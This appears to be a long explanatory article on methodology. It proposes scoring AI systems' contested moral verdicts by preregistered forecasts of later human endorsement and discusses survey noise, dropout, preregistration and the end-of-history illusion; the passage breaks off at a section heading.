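# Preregistered forecasts of which AI moral verdicts people will later endorse

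## The method in outline

A preregistered forecast of moral endorsement is a dated, public prediction about whether people will come to accept a particular moral judgment. Researchers could use such forecasts to examine the moral judgments of AI systems, above all large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People already put moral questions to these systems, and some of the answers go against what most people think. In those cases, there is no agreed way to tell whether the system has noticed something that most people miss or has made a mistake. Researchers using the forecasting test would instead ask whether people will agree with the judgment after they have had time to reflect, and which forecasters can predict this. Anyone can check the forecasts by waiting.

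In an invented example, a researcher asks an AI system whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat when alternatives are easy to get, and the system says it is. That answer, with its wording fixed, is the *verdict*. The researcher puts the same sentence to 1,000 people, and 300 agree with it. Since most of them reject it, the verdict is *contested*.

The researcher now chooses a *reflection procedure*, which is what these people will do before she asks them again. They might read arguments on both sides, discuss the matter in small groups, or simply live for two more years. *Later endorsement* is their agreement with the verdict when she asks again, on a date she sets at the start. Before the reflection procedure begins, the AI system gives a *forecast* that 36 percent will agree in two years, with a 20 percent chance that a majority will. The researcher then *locks* the test by putting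 the forecast, the questions and the scoring rules into a dated public record before the outcome can be known.

Two years later, 34 percent agree. The forecast missed by two points. The simplest alternative, the *persistence baseline*, predicts that opinion will stay the same, and it missed by four. The AI system's error on this verdict was half the baseline's, but this is weak evidence. Two separate samples of 1,000 people would differ by four points or more about one time in twenty by chance alone, so a real test needs many verdicts.

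### Why there is no answer key

Moral verdicts can't be checked the way a sum or a piece of code can. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, that the main obstacle to using AI for philosophy is that the answers generally can't be verified. People who evaluate the ethics of AI systems therefore rely on substitutes, each of which fails on contested verdicts.

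The most common substitute is agreement with people today. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes the usual practice of counting a model as better aligned when it picks the same answer as human annotators. The paper reports that on 500 moral questions, models often matched the human majority but gave systematically different moral grounds for their answers. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) draw a comparison with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics.

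The problem is worse for a contested verdict, because scoring by agreement counts it as wrong by construction. The meat verdict scores 30 percent today whether it is a mistake or an early insight. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises this concern on a larger scale, warning that human annotations carry the moral blind spots of their time, and gives the abolition of slavery as an example of a society overcoming one. Unpopularity is no evidence that a verdict is right, and many unpopular moral claims deserve to be unpopular, but today's agreement rates don't distinguish those claims from early insights.

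More careful grading helps only somewhat. A dataset called MoReBench has human-written scoring rubrics for the moral analysis of 1,000 cases, and leading models did poorly when evaluators graded their open-ended answers against those rubrics. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) instead has the models write rubrics for the same cases, as the humans did, and finds that these come closer to the human rubrics than the open-ended answers did. The same human judgments can therefore make the models look bad or good, depending on how the evaluator uses them. Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare answers on five aspects of moral reasoning, such as picking out the relevant features of a case and weighing them. On familiar scenarios the models did as well as non-expert humans or better, but on new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones, several did significantly worse.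 This tests reasoning better than matching labels does, but the raters were people of the present day, and if they share a blind spot, it will affect the scores.

Consistency checks do not use human raters. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* starts from the premise that humans become "poor proxies for ground truth" if a model surpasses human judgment, and proposes looking for answers that break logical rules. Its test cases include chess positions and forecasts. A model that condemned a practice in one sentence and excused the same practice in the next would fail such a check, though a model with coherent but mistaken moral views would pass.

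Bentham's Bulldog describes a different proposal from Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason by different rules, for instance giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would find out which rules do best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to the systems that use those rules. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions, which a system that does well in physics may lack.

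Forecasting later endorsement resembles Shulman's plan, but its checkable questions are much closer to ethics. How close depends on what moral truth is. On some views, moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, so later endorsement gives a rough, early sample of what they would value. On other views, moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Later endorsement is then indirect evidence at best, and there is still the old philosophical problem of how to recognise a moral expert without already knowing the answers.

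### Verdict, forecast and outcome

The verdict "Buying this meat is wrong" is a claim about ethics. The forecast that 36% of people will agree with it in two years is a claim about people, so it can be true whether or not the verdict is right. The second survey measures how many people agree, and neither the verdict nor the forecast can change that result afterwards.

The verdict and the forecast are separate claims, so an AI system can give a firm verdict and still predict that hardly anyone will ever accept it. It can also judge a practice wrong and predict that the practice will grow more popular. A low forecast does not soften the verdict, and a prediction that most people will come to agree is not a moral argument. A second model, a panel of social scientists or the participants themselves can also forecast whether people will accept the same verdict.

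Confusing an AI system's moral verdicts with forecasts of which ones people will later endorse leads to bad scoring. If a researcher collects only the verdicts, waits ten years and counts how many have become majority opinion, a system that gave only safe and popular verdicts would score best. If she scores only the forecasts, a system may do very well because it knows how people will answer in 2036, even if it doesn't understand why they should answer that way. Kilov and colleagues draw this distinction between predicting human judgments and reasoning soundly.

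AI outputs also affect what people end up thinking. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) simulates a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A point *V* stands for a person's values and a point *M* for the assistant's picture of them, which lags behind because it averages over the past. At each step the assistant shifts the person's values by α(*M* − *V*), where α is the strength of its influence. When α is high and *M* updates slowly, people keep their old values after circumstances have changed, an effect known as value lock-in. The simulation has no real respondents, so it shows what could happen but gives no estimate of how often it does. In a forecasting test, assistants that mirror their users could keep opinion from changing, which would make the persistence baseline hard to beat. Assistants that argued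 for their own verdicts would have the opposite effect and might bring about the shifts they had forecast, making those forecasts *self-fulfilling*.

### Preregistration

People who have seen a study's result easily believe that they expected it. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, trace much unreliable science to this confusion of prediction with "postdiction", an explanation made up after seeing the data. They recommend preregistration, in which researchers define their questions and analysis plan before they observe the outcomes. A researcher fills in a form on a website such as OSF or AsPredicted, which issues a time-stamped document that she can publish immediately or keep private until she is ready. Researchers can still change the plan later, but readers can then see that it changed, as Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out in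 *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*.

Hofman and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of outcome matters for forecasts. Researchers wanted to predict how widely a social media post would spread. They could reach an accuracy close to 100 percent when predicting only whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, because few posts do. With the same data and model specification, their model explained about 35 percent of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who had tried both could have published the more flattering result.

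In the meat example too, the researcher can report whichever comparison she likes unless she has said beforehand which one counts. One way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Researchers average it over all the questions, and lower is better. The AI system gave a 20 percent chance of a majority, and no majority formed, so it scores 0.04. The persistence baseline gave a 0 percent chance and scores a perfect 0. The AI system's locked forecast therefore does worse than the baseline on the yes-or-no question, though the same forecast does better on the percentage.

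Preregistration thus serves two purposes here, and *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* (Ledgerwood, 2018) explains why people should keep them separate. Registering a prediction shows that the data did not shape it. Registering an analysis plan shows that the data did not shape the choice of test, which limits false positives. In Ledgerwood's account, confusing the two leads students to infer wrongly that a result is more robust because they predicted it, and leads researchers who want fewer false positives to write careful predictions but vague analysis plans.

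Researchers forecasting moral endorsement need to register both the forecasts and the analysis plan. A researcher who registers only a forecast, such as "36 percent", can still reword the question, drop inattentive participants by whatever rule suits her or leave out the verdicts that went badly. If she registers only the plan, someone can write the forecasts after seeing some of the results. Hofman and colleagues offer a two-stage template that fits this case fairly well. The first record fixes the question, the outcome, the metrics and the baselines before any modelling starts, and the second is made just before the final test. They tested the template with machine-learning researchers on a practice problem. Several of the researchers might have reported biased results without it, though a small interview study cannot show how common that would be.

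### The steps in order

1. Define the question. The researcher states whose endorsement she wants to know about, after which reflection procedure and over what *horizon*, the time between locking and measuring.
2. Choose forecasters and baselines. Candidates include the AI system itself, other models, experts, and the participants, each of whom can make a *self-forecast* of what they will later think. The persistence baseline belongs in every test.
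3. Choose the verdicts by a rule that she writes down, so that nobody can suspect her of picking the ones an AI system would find easy.
4. Lock the verdicts, the forecasts and the scoring rules in a dated public record.
5. Wait, and keep the forecasters from influencing the participants as far as possible.
6. Measure, with the same wording as the first time.
7. Score every locked forecast, including the embarrassing ones, and report the *skill score*, the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed.
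8. Interpret. A good score is evidence about forecasting ability first, and about the verdicts only with further argument.

Measurement is probably harder than it looks, because people sometimes give different answers to the same moral question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in every session for up to two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some of these changes may be real reconsideration, and some surely come from tiredness or inattention. A researcher who counts converts to the meat verdict will therefore find some even if nobody has changed their mind, so she has to compare their number with the number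 who moved the other way.

### What researchers have tried

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have carried out all eight steps on an AI system's verdicts, though parts of the design exist separately.

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) is the closest precedent, though it does not involve AI. It uses the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about a wide range of moral issues for decades. Before the 2020 data were released, the researchers predicted how opinion had shifted since 2018, and they added forecasts up to 2030. They based the predictions on a theory that an opinion gains ground when generally accepted kinds of argument support it better than its opposite. The shift to 2020 had already happened when they wrote, but a lock only requires that the forecasters cannot know the outcome. The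 statements, however, came from a survey questionnaire, and the only reflection procedure was the passing of years.

Qiu and colleagues work more directly with AI but use simulated respondents instead of real ones. They trained language models on texts from 1221 to 2022 to stand in for the people of nine successive centuries. One of their benchmarks gives an algorithm the values of each century in turn and rewards it for coming close to the values of later ones. Every outcome lies in the past, so there were no forecasts to register before the outcomes were known. The simulated respondents are modified versions of Llama 3, a 2024 model that had already learned from modern text, so a simulated thirteenth-century person may well have some twenty-first-century values.

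A 2026 proposal also treats AI alignment partly as a problem of forecasting where human values are heading. It includes tests of language models against General Social Survey data, which had mixed results. None of this work starts with a verdict that an AI system gave and most people rejected, then follows the same people through a stated period of reflection.

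## Defining and measuring later endorsement

"Will people come to agree that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong?" is too vague to score, because two careful readers could look at the same survey in 2029 and give different answers. "People" might mean Americans, everyone alive or only the study's participants. "Come to agree" sets no date and leaves open whether slight agreement on a seven-point scale counts. The researcher from the meat example has to remove these ambiguities before she locks anything, because each one would let her count a miss as a hit later.

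### Making the question settleable

Participants have to judge the same claim that the AI system made. If the researcher simplifies the sentence for the survey, she should check that the system still agrees with the new version. Suppose she chooses "It is morally wrong to buy meat from factory farms when alternatives are easy to get." Some people will disagree only because they think alternatives are hard to get, but without the last clause the sentence would be a stronger verdict than the one the system gave.

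The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, working at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, surveyed Americans about ways of settling moral disagreements, such as democracy or debate. Reversing the order of the answer options made little difference, and neither did asking how good the result would be instead of how much people agreed. Support fell when they told people that the procedure would go against their own view on abortion, and it fell a lot when they replaced wise, benevolent human decision-makers with wise, benevolent AIs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing on the same people instead of separate groups, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

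The researcher keeps the wording identical at every measurement and doesn't mention consequences such as a ban or higher prices. She also doesn't tell participants that the verdict came from an AI system, because their answers would then partly reflect what they think of AI.

The meaning of a sentence can change between surveys even when its wording stays the same. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions that the General Social Survey had put to the same Americans three times over four years. The question with the strongest sign of lasting change was about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch, mostly because the country had changed presidents between two of the surveys. The meaning of "factory farms" could shift in the same way if a new law banned cages. A short definition under the sentence helps,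 such as "Factory farms keep large numbers of animals indoors for most or all of their lives."

Whom to survey depends on what the forecast is for. A random sample of a country's adults supports claims about that country but is expensive. Volunteers from an online panel are cheap and easy to contact again, but they rarely resemble the country's population. One could also argue for surveying only people who have thought hard about animals and food, since their later views are closer to what reflection would produce, but the criteria for who qualifies could determine the result.

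The reflection procedure determines what the result means. Guided reflection takes an hour or a few days. In a deliberative poll, for example, a random sample studies balanced briefing papers, discusses them in moderated small groups and questions experts, as American voters did at America in One Room in 2019. The researcher knows what participants read and can randomly assign who reads it, so she can tell what caused a change in their views. But she also chose the readings, and participants may guess what she hopes to find. Waiting for years is closer to what most people mean by changing one's mind, because people encounter the issue through family, work, illness and the news. Over that time, however, the researcher can't separate changes caused by reflection from those caused by fashion or AI assistants.

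The date of measurement matters for similar reasons. If a researcher measures right after guided reflection, she learns only whether the arguments work while they are fresh. If she waits two years without guided reflection, she may see no change, since Kiley and Vaisey estimate that on most of their questions fewer than 1 percent of people changed their view in a lasting way over two years. After twenty years there would be more change, but many participants would have died or moved, and the AI system that gave the verdict would be obsolete.

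A seven-point response scale picks up small movements, but the researcher must decide which ones count as a change in judgment. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to rate the same moral dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 49 percent of the ratings changed, but only 14 percent crossed the midpoint of the scale. They suggest that later studies consider a two-option scale, because a rating one point off the midpoint may reflect either a mild judgment or indecision. Asking "agree or disagree?" and then "how strongly?" makes clear which side a person chose and keeps most of the detail.

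Measuring endorsement also requires a rule for counting "not sure" answers. If 34 percent of people agree, 50 percent disagree and 16 percent are not sure, the agreement rate is 34 percent with the "not sure" answers included and about 40 percent without them.

A threshold such as "a majority" is easy to understand, and it gives a yes-or-no outcome that a Brier score can use. It also discards information, because a rise from 30 to 49 percent counts the same as no rise. Near the threshold, chance decides: with 1,000 respondents, a reading of 51 percent has a margin of error of about three points. The researcher could demand that the whole margin clear 50 percent. It is simpler to let the measured figure settle the question and leave forecasters to allow for sampling error in their probabilities. She asks each forecaster for a percentage and for the probability of a majority, and locks these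 rules:

| Choice | Rule for the meat verdict |
|---|---|
| Wording | "It is morally wrong to buy meat from factory farms when alternatives are easy to get," with the one-line definition of factory farms |
| Population | A random sample of 1,000 adults living in the United States in March 2027 |
| Reflection procedure | Two years of ordinary life, with no material from the researcher |
| Dates | 1–14 March 2027 and 1–14 March 2029, away from national elections |
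| Response scale | Agree, disagree or not sure, then a question about strength |
| Endorsement | "Agree" at any strength, as a share of all who answer; "not sure" does not count as agreement |
| Threshold | More than 50 percent of the measured answers |
| Cancellation | No score if fewer than 600 of the 1,000 answer the second time |

### Individual and population outcomes

Suppose all 1,000 people answer again in 2029. Of the 700 who did not agree in 2027, 110 now agree, and of the 300 who agreed, 70 no longer do. The population outcome is the share who agree, which has risen from 30 to 34 percent. The individual outcomes record whether each of the 1,000 people changed sides, and 180 did.

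Individual outcomes provide more data, show who changed their answer, and suit a test in which participants forecast their own later views. But they are very noisy. Suppose everybody has a settled view and the same chance *e* of giving the opposite answer on a particular day, through haste or a bad mood. The chance that a person gives different answers on two days is then 2*e*(1 − *e*). If that equals 14 percent, as with the dilemmas, *e* is about 7.6 percent. A forecaster who knew everybody's settled view would still mispredict the answers of 7 or 8 people in 100.

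In a population share, mistakes in opposite directions mostly cancel. But the share can rise even when nobody changes their mind, because the young people who reach adulthood may disagree with the older people who die. If 4 percent of adults are replaced this way over two years, and half of the newcomers agree with the verdict compared with a fifth of the people they replace, the share rises by 1.2 points. American opinion on gay marriage and on legalising marijuana shifted considerably in the years around Kiley and Vaisey's study. Their results suggest that many individuals changed their view of gay marriage, whereas the change on marijuana came mainly from one generation replacing another.

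A forecast of what people will think after reflection should not get credit when opinion shifts only because some people have died. So the researcher follows the same people and reports the share who endorse the verdict. This also makes the estimate of change more precise. Only the 180 people who switched contribute to the uncertainty, so the margin of error on the change is about two and a half points, compared with four for two separate samples.

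### How much answers change by themselves

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to judge the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, without giving them any reason to reconsider. In each dilemma, someone can save five people by causing the death of one, and participants rated whether the person should do it. The experimenters changed the characters' names between sessions so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories. Of the 288 people who completed both sessions properly, between 8 and 20 percent switched sides, depending on the dilemma, and more than half switched on at least one. Keswani and colleagues found a similar range, 6 to 20 percent, when they repeated kidney-allocation cases.

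Some of these people could have changed their minds on reflection, so the experimenters asked them back for a third session. Most of the changes did not last. The odds of switching in the third session were about five times as high for people who had already switched in the second. People who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their ratings. These results don't rule out reflection, since people can reconsider more than once, but they make it an unlikely explanation for most of the changes.

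*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier thesis from the same project, helps show how much of the change was temporary. Ratings that moved one way in one interval tended to move the other way in the next, and the slope relating the second change to the first was −0.39. The slope would be about −0.5 if all the movement were noise around a fixed opinion, and 0 if every change had lasted.

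Rehren also reanalysed a survey in which 127 people rated general moral statements, such as whether hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Depending on the type of statement, between 13 and 20 percent had switched sides after two and a half years, and between 10 and 15 percent switched over the following year. People therefore switched about as often in a week on the dilemmas as in a year or more on the statements. The two studies used different items and participants, and Rehren warns that the statements might have been steadier over a shorter interval. Still, if ordinary life were steadily changing people's moral views, one would expect a bigger gap between a week and two and a half years.

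Kiley and Vaisey separate lasting from temporary change with three measurements. Two are not enough, because a person who says "no" and then "yes" may have changed her mind or may have slipped once. Their model predicts the third answer, *y*₃, from the first two:

E(*y*₃) = α + β[φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁]

Here β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of the two. If people have settled views and their answers only fluctuate around them, the order of the first two answers doesn't help predict the third, and φ is 0.5. If people update and keep the new view, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ moves towards 1. For most of the 183 questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183, about 40 percent, there was no evidence of updating.

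Their example is the question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes were random, about 129 of the 257 would give the second answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the people with evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because the expected total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 were equally likely to give either answer. Even 37 people would be only 1.6 percent of the sample.

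These results make the persistence baseline look strong, with some qualifications. The method puts any shift that moves everybody in the same direction into α and doesn't count it as updating, but a forecaster of public opinion would hope to predict exactly that kind of shift. Younger people also changed more on some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, where all the evidence of updating came from people aged 30 or under. Four years may also be too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, argues that the finding of stability comes from short-running data, and cites growing evidence that people change after major life transitions. For the meat verdict, a ten-year horizon could give quite different results from a two-year one.

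### Dropout, survey mode and memory

A researcher who follows only the people who rejected a verdict will mistake regression to the mean for persuasion. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people agree with a verdict at first. Nobody's view changes, but in the second survey 70 people switch their answer from "agree" to "disagree" and 70 switch the other way, so the share who agree stays at 30 percent. If the researcher contacts only the 700 who did not agree at first, she finds that 70 of them now do and reports that 10 percent were converted, when some had just given an unusual answer the first time. The same problem arises when she selects verdicts. If she tests 200 verdicts on 100 people each and keeps the least popular, some will have scored low by luck and will score higher next time. She should measure them again with a new sample before she calls any of them contested.

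Dropout can distort the results as much as noise can. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and paid a bonus for completing all three sessions, which took about two weeks. They still had usable answers from only 241, because some people did not come back and others failed attention checks. In the meat example, suppose again that nobody changes their mind, and that 80 percent of those who agreed return in 2029 but only 60 percent of the others do. The second survey then has 240 people who agree out of 660, or 36 percent. The AI system's forecast of 36 percent would look perfect even though nobody had changed their mind. To catch this, the researcher compares the returners' answers with their own first answers, which were also 36 percent in favour. She also locks a rule for weighting the returners to match the original sample.

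Changing the survey mode, such as from an interviewer to a web form, can also shift answers, because some people give unpopular opinions more readily when nobody is listening. The General Social Survey had to change its method in 2021, which complicates comparisons with earlier years. A researcher who can't keep the same mode should use both modes at the second date and assign people to them at random.

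Researchers should ask for people's opinions afresh each time and work out any change from the records, rather than ask people in 2029 whether they have changed their minds. People are unreliable at reporting such changes. In the third session of the dilemma experiment, 16 percent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, but some of them had not changed any rating. Those who reported a change and had changed a rating accounted for only about 17 percent of the changes. Someone who has come to agree with the meat verdict may sincerely believe she always did.

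Repeated surveys can also alter the opinions people hold or report. Kiley and Vaisey write that answering a question may push people to form a firmer view or look for information, or that people may stick to their first answer to stay consistent even though they have changed their mind.

### How far reflection moves opinion

Guided reflection has to change moral judgments more than noise alone does. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people sometimes revised a moral judgment after meeting a compelling counter-argument or noticing that the judgment clashed with a principle they held. They recommend testing this directly by having some participants read arguments against their own view between sessions.

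An experiment from September 2026 suggests that reflection can change what people think about the world without changing their values much. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to one of two language models. Half talked to Talkie, a model trained only on English text published before 1930, and half talked to GPT-5.5, a current model. Participants also predicted how their model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. The median session took 22 minutes. Before and after it, participants rated how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

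The participants believed, as people tend to, that morality has declined. After talking to the 1930 model, they lowered their rating of the morality of people a hundred years ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while their rating of people today stayed about the same. The perceived decline shrank by 0.87 points, compared with 0.08 points among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Participants also rated how much the conversation had made them reconsider their own perspectives and values. The 1930 group scored 0.25 points higher than the GPT-5.5 group on this question, a standardised difference of 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Many participants wrote that their core values had not changed, though they had become more aware of how much moral judgments depend on time and place.

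Yakura and colleagues measured these effects within minutes, so nobody knows whether they lasted. They also did not ask participants for their own moral verdicts before and after, which a test of later endorsement would need. The two models differed in size, style and ability, so the effect may not come from the 1930 cutoff alone. The experiment is still a good argument for control groups. When participants rated how well people lived up to their values, the perceived decline shrank by 0.82 points with the 1930 model and by 0.21 points with GPT-5.5. Without the comparison, the experimenters would have overestimated the 1930 model's effect by about a third.

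Long-run change can be much larger, but it seems to depend on what is happening in public life. Gay rights was the clearest exception in Kiley and Vaisey's data. Answers to all six questions on it showed evidence of lasting change, at a time when leading politicians, including Barack Obama, were coming out in favour of gay marriage. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this, because theories of public opinion predict that people revise their views on a prominent issue when leaders do. If that is right, the best clue to opinion on factory farming in 2029 may be whether politicians take up the cause, and the strength of the arguments may matter less.

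### A design with a repeat-test group

The researcher can measure the noise directly by adding a repeat-test group, people who answer the same question again after an interval too short for much real change. She draws the main group and the repeat-test group from the same sample at random, and recruits a third group in 2029 that has never seen the question:

| Group of 1,000 | March 2027 | One week later | March 2029 | One week later |
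|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | Answers | – | Answers | Answers |
| Repeat-test group | Answers | Answers | – | – |
| Fresh sample | – | – | Answers | – |

Suppose that within a week 70 people in the repeat-test group move to "agree" and 70 move away from it. The question produces that much switching by itself. In the main group, 110 people moved to "agree" over two years and 70 moved away. Noise alone would produce about 70 of those 110 apparent converts, which leaves about 40. A researcher who reported 110 converts would have overstated the real change almost threefold.

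The last measurement, a week after the main one in 2029, checks this figure in another way. If 70 of the 110 are wobblers and 40 are real converts, about half of the wobblers and nearly all of the converts should agree again, so she would expect about 75 to still agree. If only 55 do, the whole rise was probably noise.

The fresh sample shows whether answering in 2027 affected people's answers in 2029. If the main group is at 34 percent and the fresh sample at 30, repeated questioning may have changed participants' answers, although a four-point gap between separate samples could still be chance. The fresh sample will include some people who were too young to take part in 2027, so this comparison should exclude them.

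The design for guided reflection is simpler. The researcher randomly assigns half of the participants to read the arguments and the other half to read something unrelated, then has everyone answer on the same dates, including one several months later. Noise, repeated questioning and events in the news affect both halves alike, so the difference between their answers is the effect of the arguments. The groups must be large. With 1,000 people in each half and as much switching as in the example above, the margin of error on the difference is about three and a half points, so a real effect of four points would be barely detectable.

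A week may be too short for the repeat-test group, because some people will remember their answers and repeat them, which makes the answers look more stable than they are. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong disguised their stories by changing the names, but a researcher who has fixed a verdict's wording can't do this. She can instead place the verdict among thirty other questions or wait three weeks. Waiting longer lets people forget, but it also gives them more time to change their minds.

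## How well people predict changes in their own values

The cheapest way to forecast people's views is to ask them to predict their own. When the researcher surveys 1,000 Americans about factory-farmed meat in March 2027, she can also ask whether they will agree with the same sentence in March 2029. Participants know things that no AI system or panel of experts knows, for instance that a daughter has just turned vegetarian or that a documentary has been bothering them for weeks. If their predictions were accurate enough, the researcher would hardly need the second survey. The evidence suggests that they are not that accurate, although psychologists disagree about how large the errors are and what causes them.

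### The end-of-history illusion

The best-known evidence comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all of them visitors to the website of a popular television show. Some predicted how they would change over the next decade, and others reported how they had changed over the last one. The study compared predictors of each age with reporters ten years older. A 30-year-old looking ahead and a 40-year-old looking back both describe the years from 30 to 40, so on average they should describe about the same amount of change.

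In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security, on the Schwartz Value Inventory, a standard questionnaire. They were then randomly assigned to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. Change was measured as the absolute difference between the two ratings. People who predicted their future values expected less change than older people who recalled their past ones remembered. The difference shrank with age but remained among people over 50.

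Personality and preferences showed the same pattern. In the preferences study, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday, and their best friend, and said whether each had been different ten years ago or would be different in ten years. The experimenters chose these simple facts because people are unlikely to misremember them. In the paper's regression estimates, the gap was larger for values (−0.46) than for personality (−0.14) or preferences (−0.19).

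A last study, with 170 people, measured the error in dollars. Some participants named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it play in ten years. The others named their favourite band of ten years ago and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80, so people seemed willing to pay 61 percent more because they assumed their tastes would last.

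Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two causes, which their data cannot test. People like to think that their values are admirable and that they know themselves well, and the prospect of change threatens both beliefs. People also find it hard to imagine the particular ways they might change, and may mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

### Recalled change and measured change

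None of these studies followed people over time, so the gap could mean that people predict too little change or that they remember too much. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using 3,808 adults in a long-running American survey called MIDUS who had answered a personality questionnaire twice, about nine years apart. They measured agreement between two sets of ratings on a scale where 1 means no change and lower numbers mean more change. Agreement between the two MIDUS measurements was 0.52. In their own samples, it was 0.51 between current and recalled personality and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. They concluded that people had recalled the amount of change fairly accurately and had predicted too little.

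The study included no such check for values. Its values result compares predictions with memories, so it doesn't show how much participants' values really changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, a critique published by the British Psychological Society, pointed this out within days. He also noted that the personality check compared two different questionnaires, and that the concert study was unfair because people may have disliked an old favourite band's later albums or seen it play several times since, but can't yet know whether either will happen with a current favourite.

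The personality check has another weakness. The 0.52 comes from two separate occasions, so it includes week-to-week noise, while the 0.65 comes from a single sitting and doesn't. Suppose people's scores on a questionnaire agree at 0.8 when they retake it after two weeks. If their real personalities agreed at 0.65 over ten years, the measured agreement would be about 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. The predictors would have been right, and the reporters, at 0.51, would have exaggerated how much they had changed. If the two-week agreement were 0.92, the measured agreement would be 0.60, and noise would explain a little over a third of the gap between 0.65 and 0.52. Both reliabilities are realistic for short personality questionnaires, so the check is weaker evidence for the illusion than it first appears.

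Later work has confirmed the gap between recalled and predicted change without settling whether the recollections or the predictions are wrong. *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) compared 3,987 Americans in the MIDUS survey with 1,027 people in its Japanese counterpart. On a scale from 0 to 10, recalled change in life satisfaction exceeded predicted change by 0.34 points in the United States and 0.16 in Japan. A second study of 1,609 people found the gap for personality in both countries, again larger among Americans, but neither study measured values.

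Haas and Omura also found that, averaged over five areas of life, the Americans rated their lives ten years earlier as worse than now, while the Japanese rated them as better. In the American sample, people with higher self-esteem showed a larger gap for life satisfaction. This fits an older theory that people belittle their past selves to feel that they have grown. If they do, some of the change they recall never happened. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021), a report on the work for the British Psychological Society, called the illusion well documented in Western populations. The gap is well documented, but the claim that it is a forecasting error is much less so.

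### When "no change" is the best guess

Jarrett's most interesting objection is that predicting no change can be the right forecast even for someone who knows that her values will probably change. Suppose that over ten years a woman's rating of security is equally likely to rise by two points, fall by two points or stay the same, and she knows this. If she forecasts no change, her expected squared error is (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.7. If she forecasts a rise of two points, it is (0 + 16 + 4)/3, or about 6.7. She should therefore forecast no change. But an experimenter who compares the sizes of predicted and actual change will find a predicted change of 0 and an average actual change of 1.3, and may conclude that she suffers from an illusion.

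Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They asked 1,163 people only how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or how much they would over the next ten, which people could answer without knowing the direction of the change. Participants still predicted less change over the next decade than those ten years older remembered from the last one. Jarrett thought this did not fully answer the objection. The test does show that uncertainty about direction can't explain the whole gap, but it again relies on memory, and it doesn't measure change in any particular value, so the objection still stands for the ten values themselves.

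Not knowing which way one's values will change is less of a problem when predicting a moral verdict, because someone who disagrees with the meat sentence today can only move toward agreeing with it. However, a yes-or-no question still doesn't record how likely she thinks that change is. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she will agree in two years, her best answer to "Will you agree in 2029?" is no. If everyone reasons this way, the self-forecasts predict no change, even if 20 percent of them later switch. The researcher should therefore ask for a probability, which lets people say that they will probably think the same without claiming to be certain.

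### The dispute over life satisfaction

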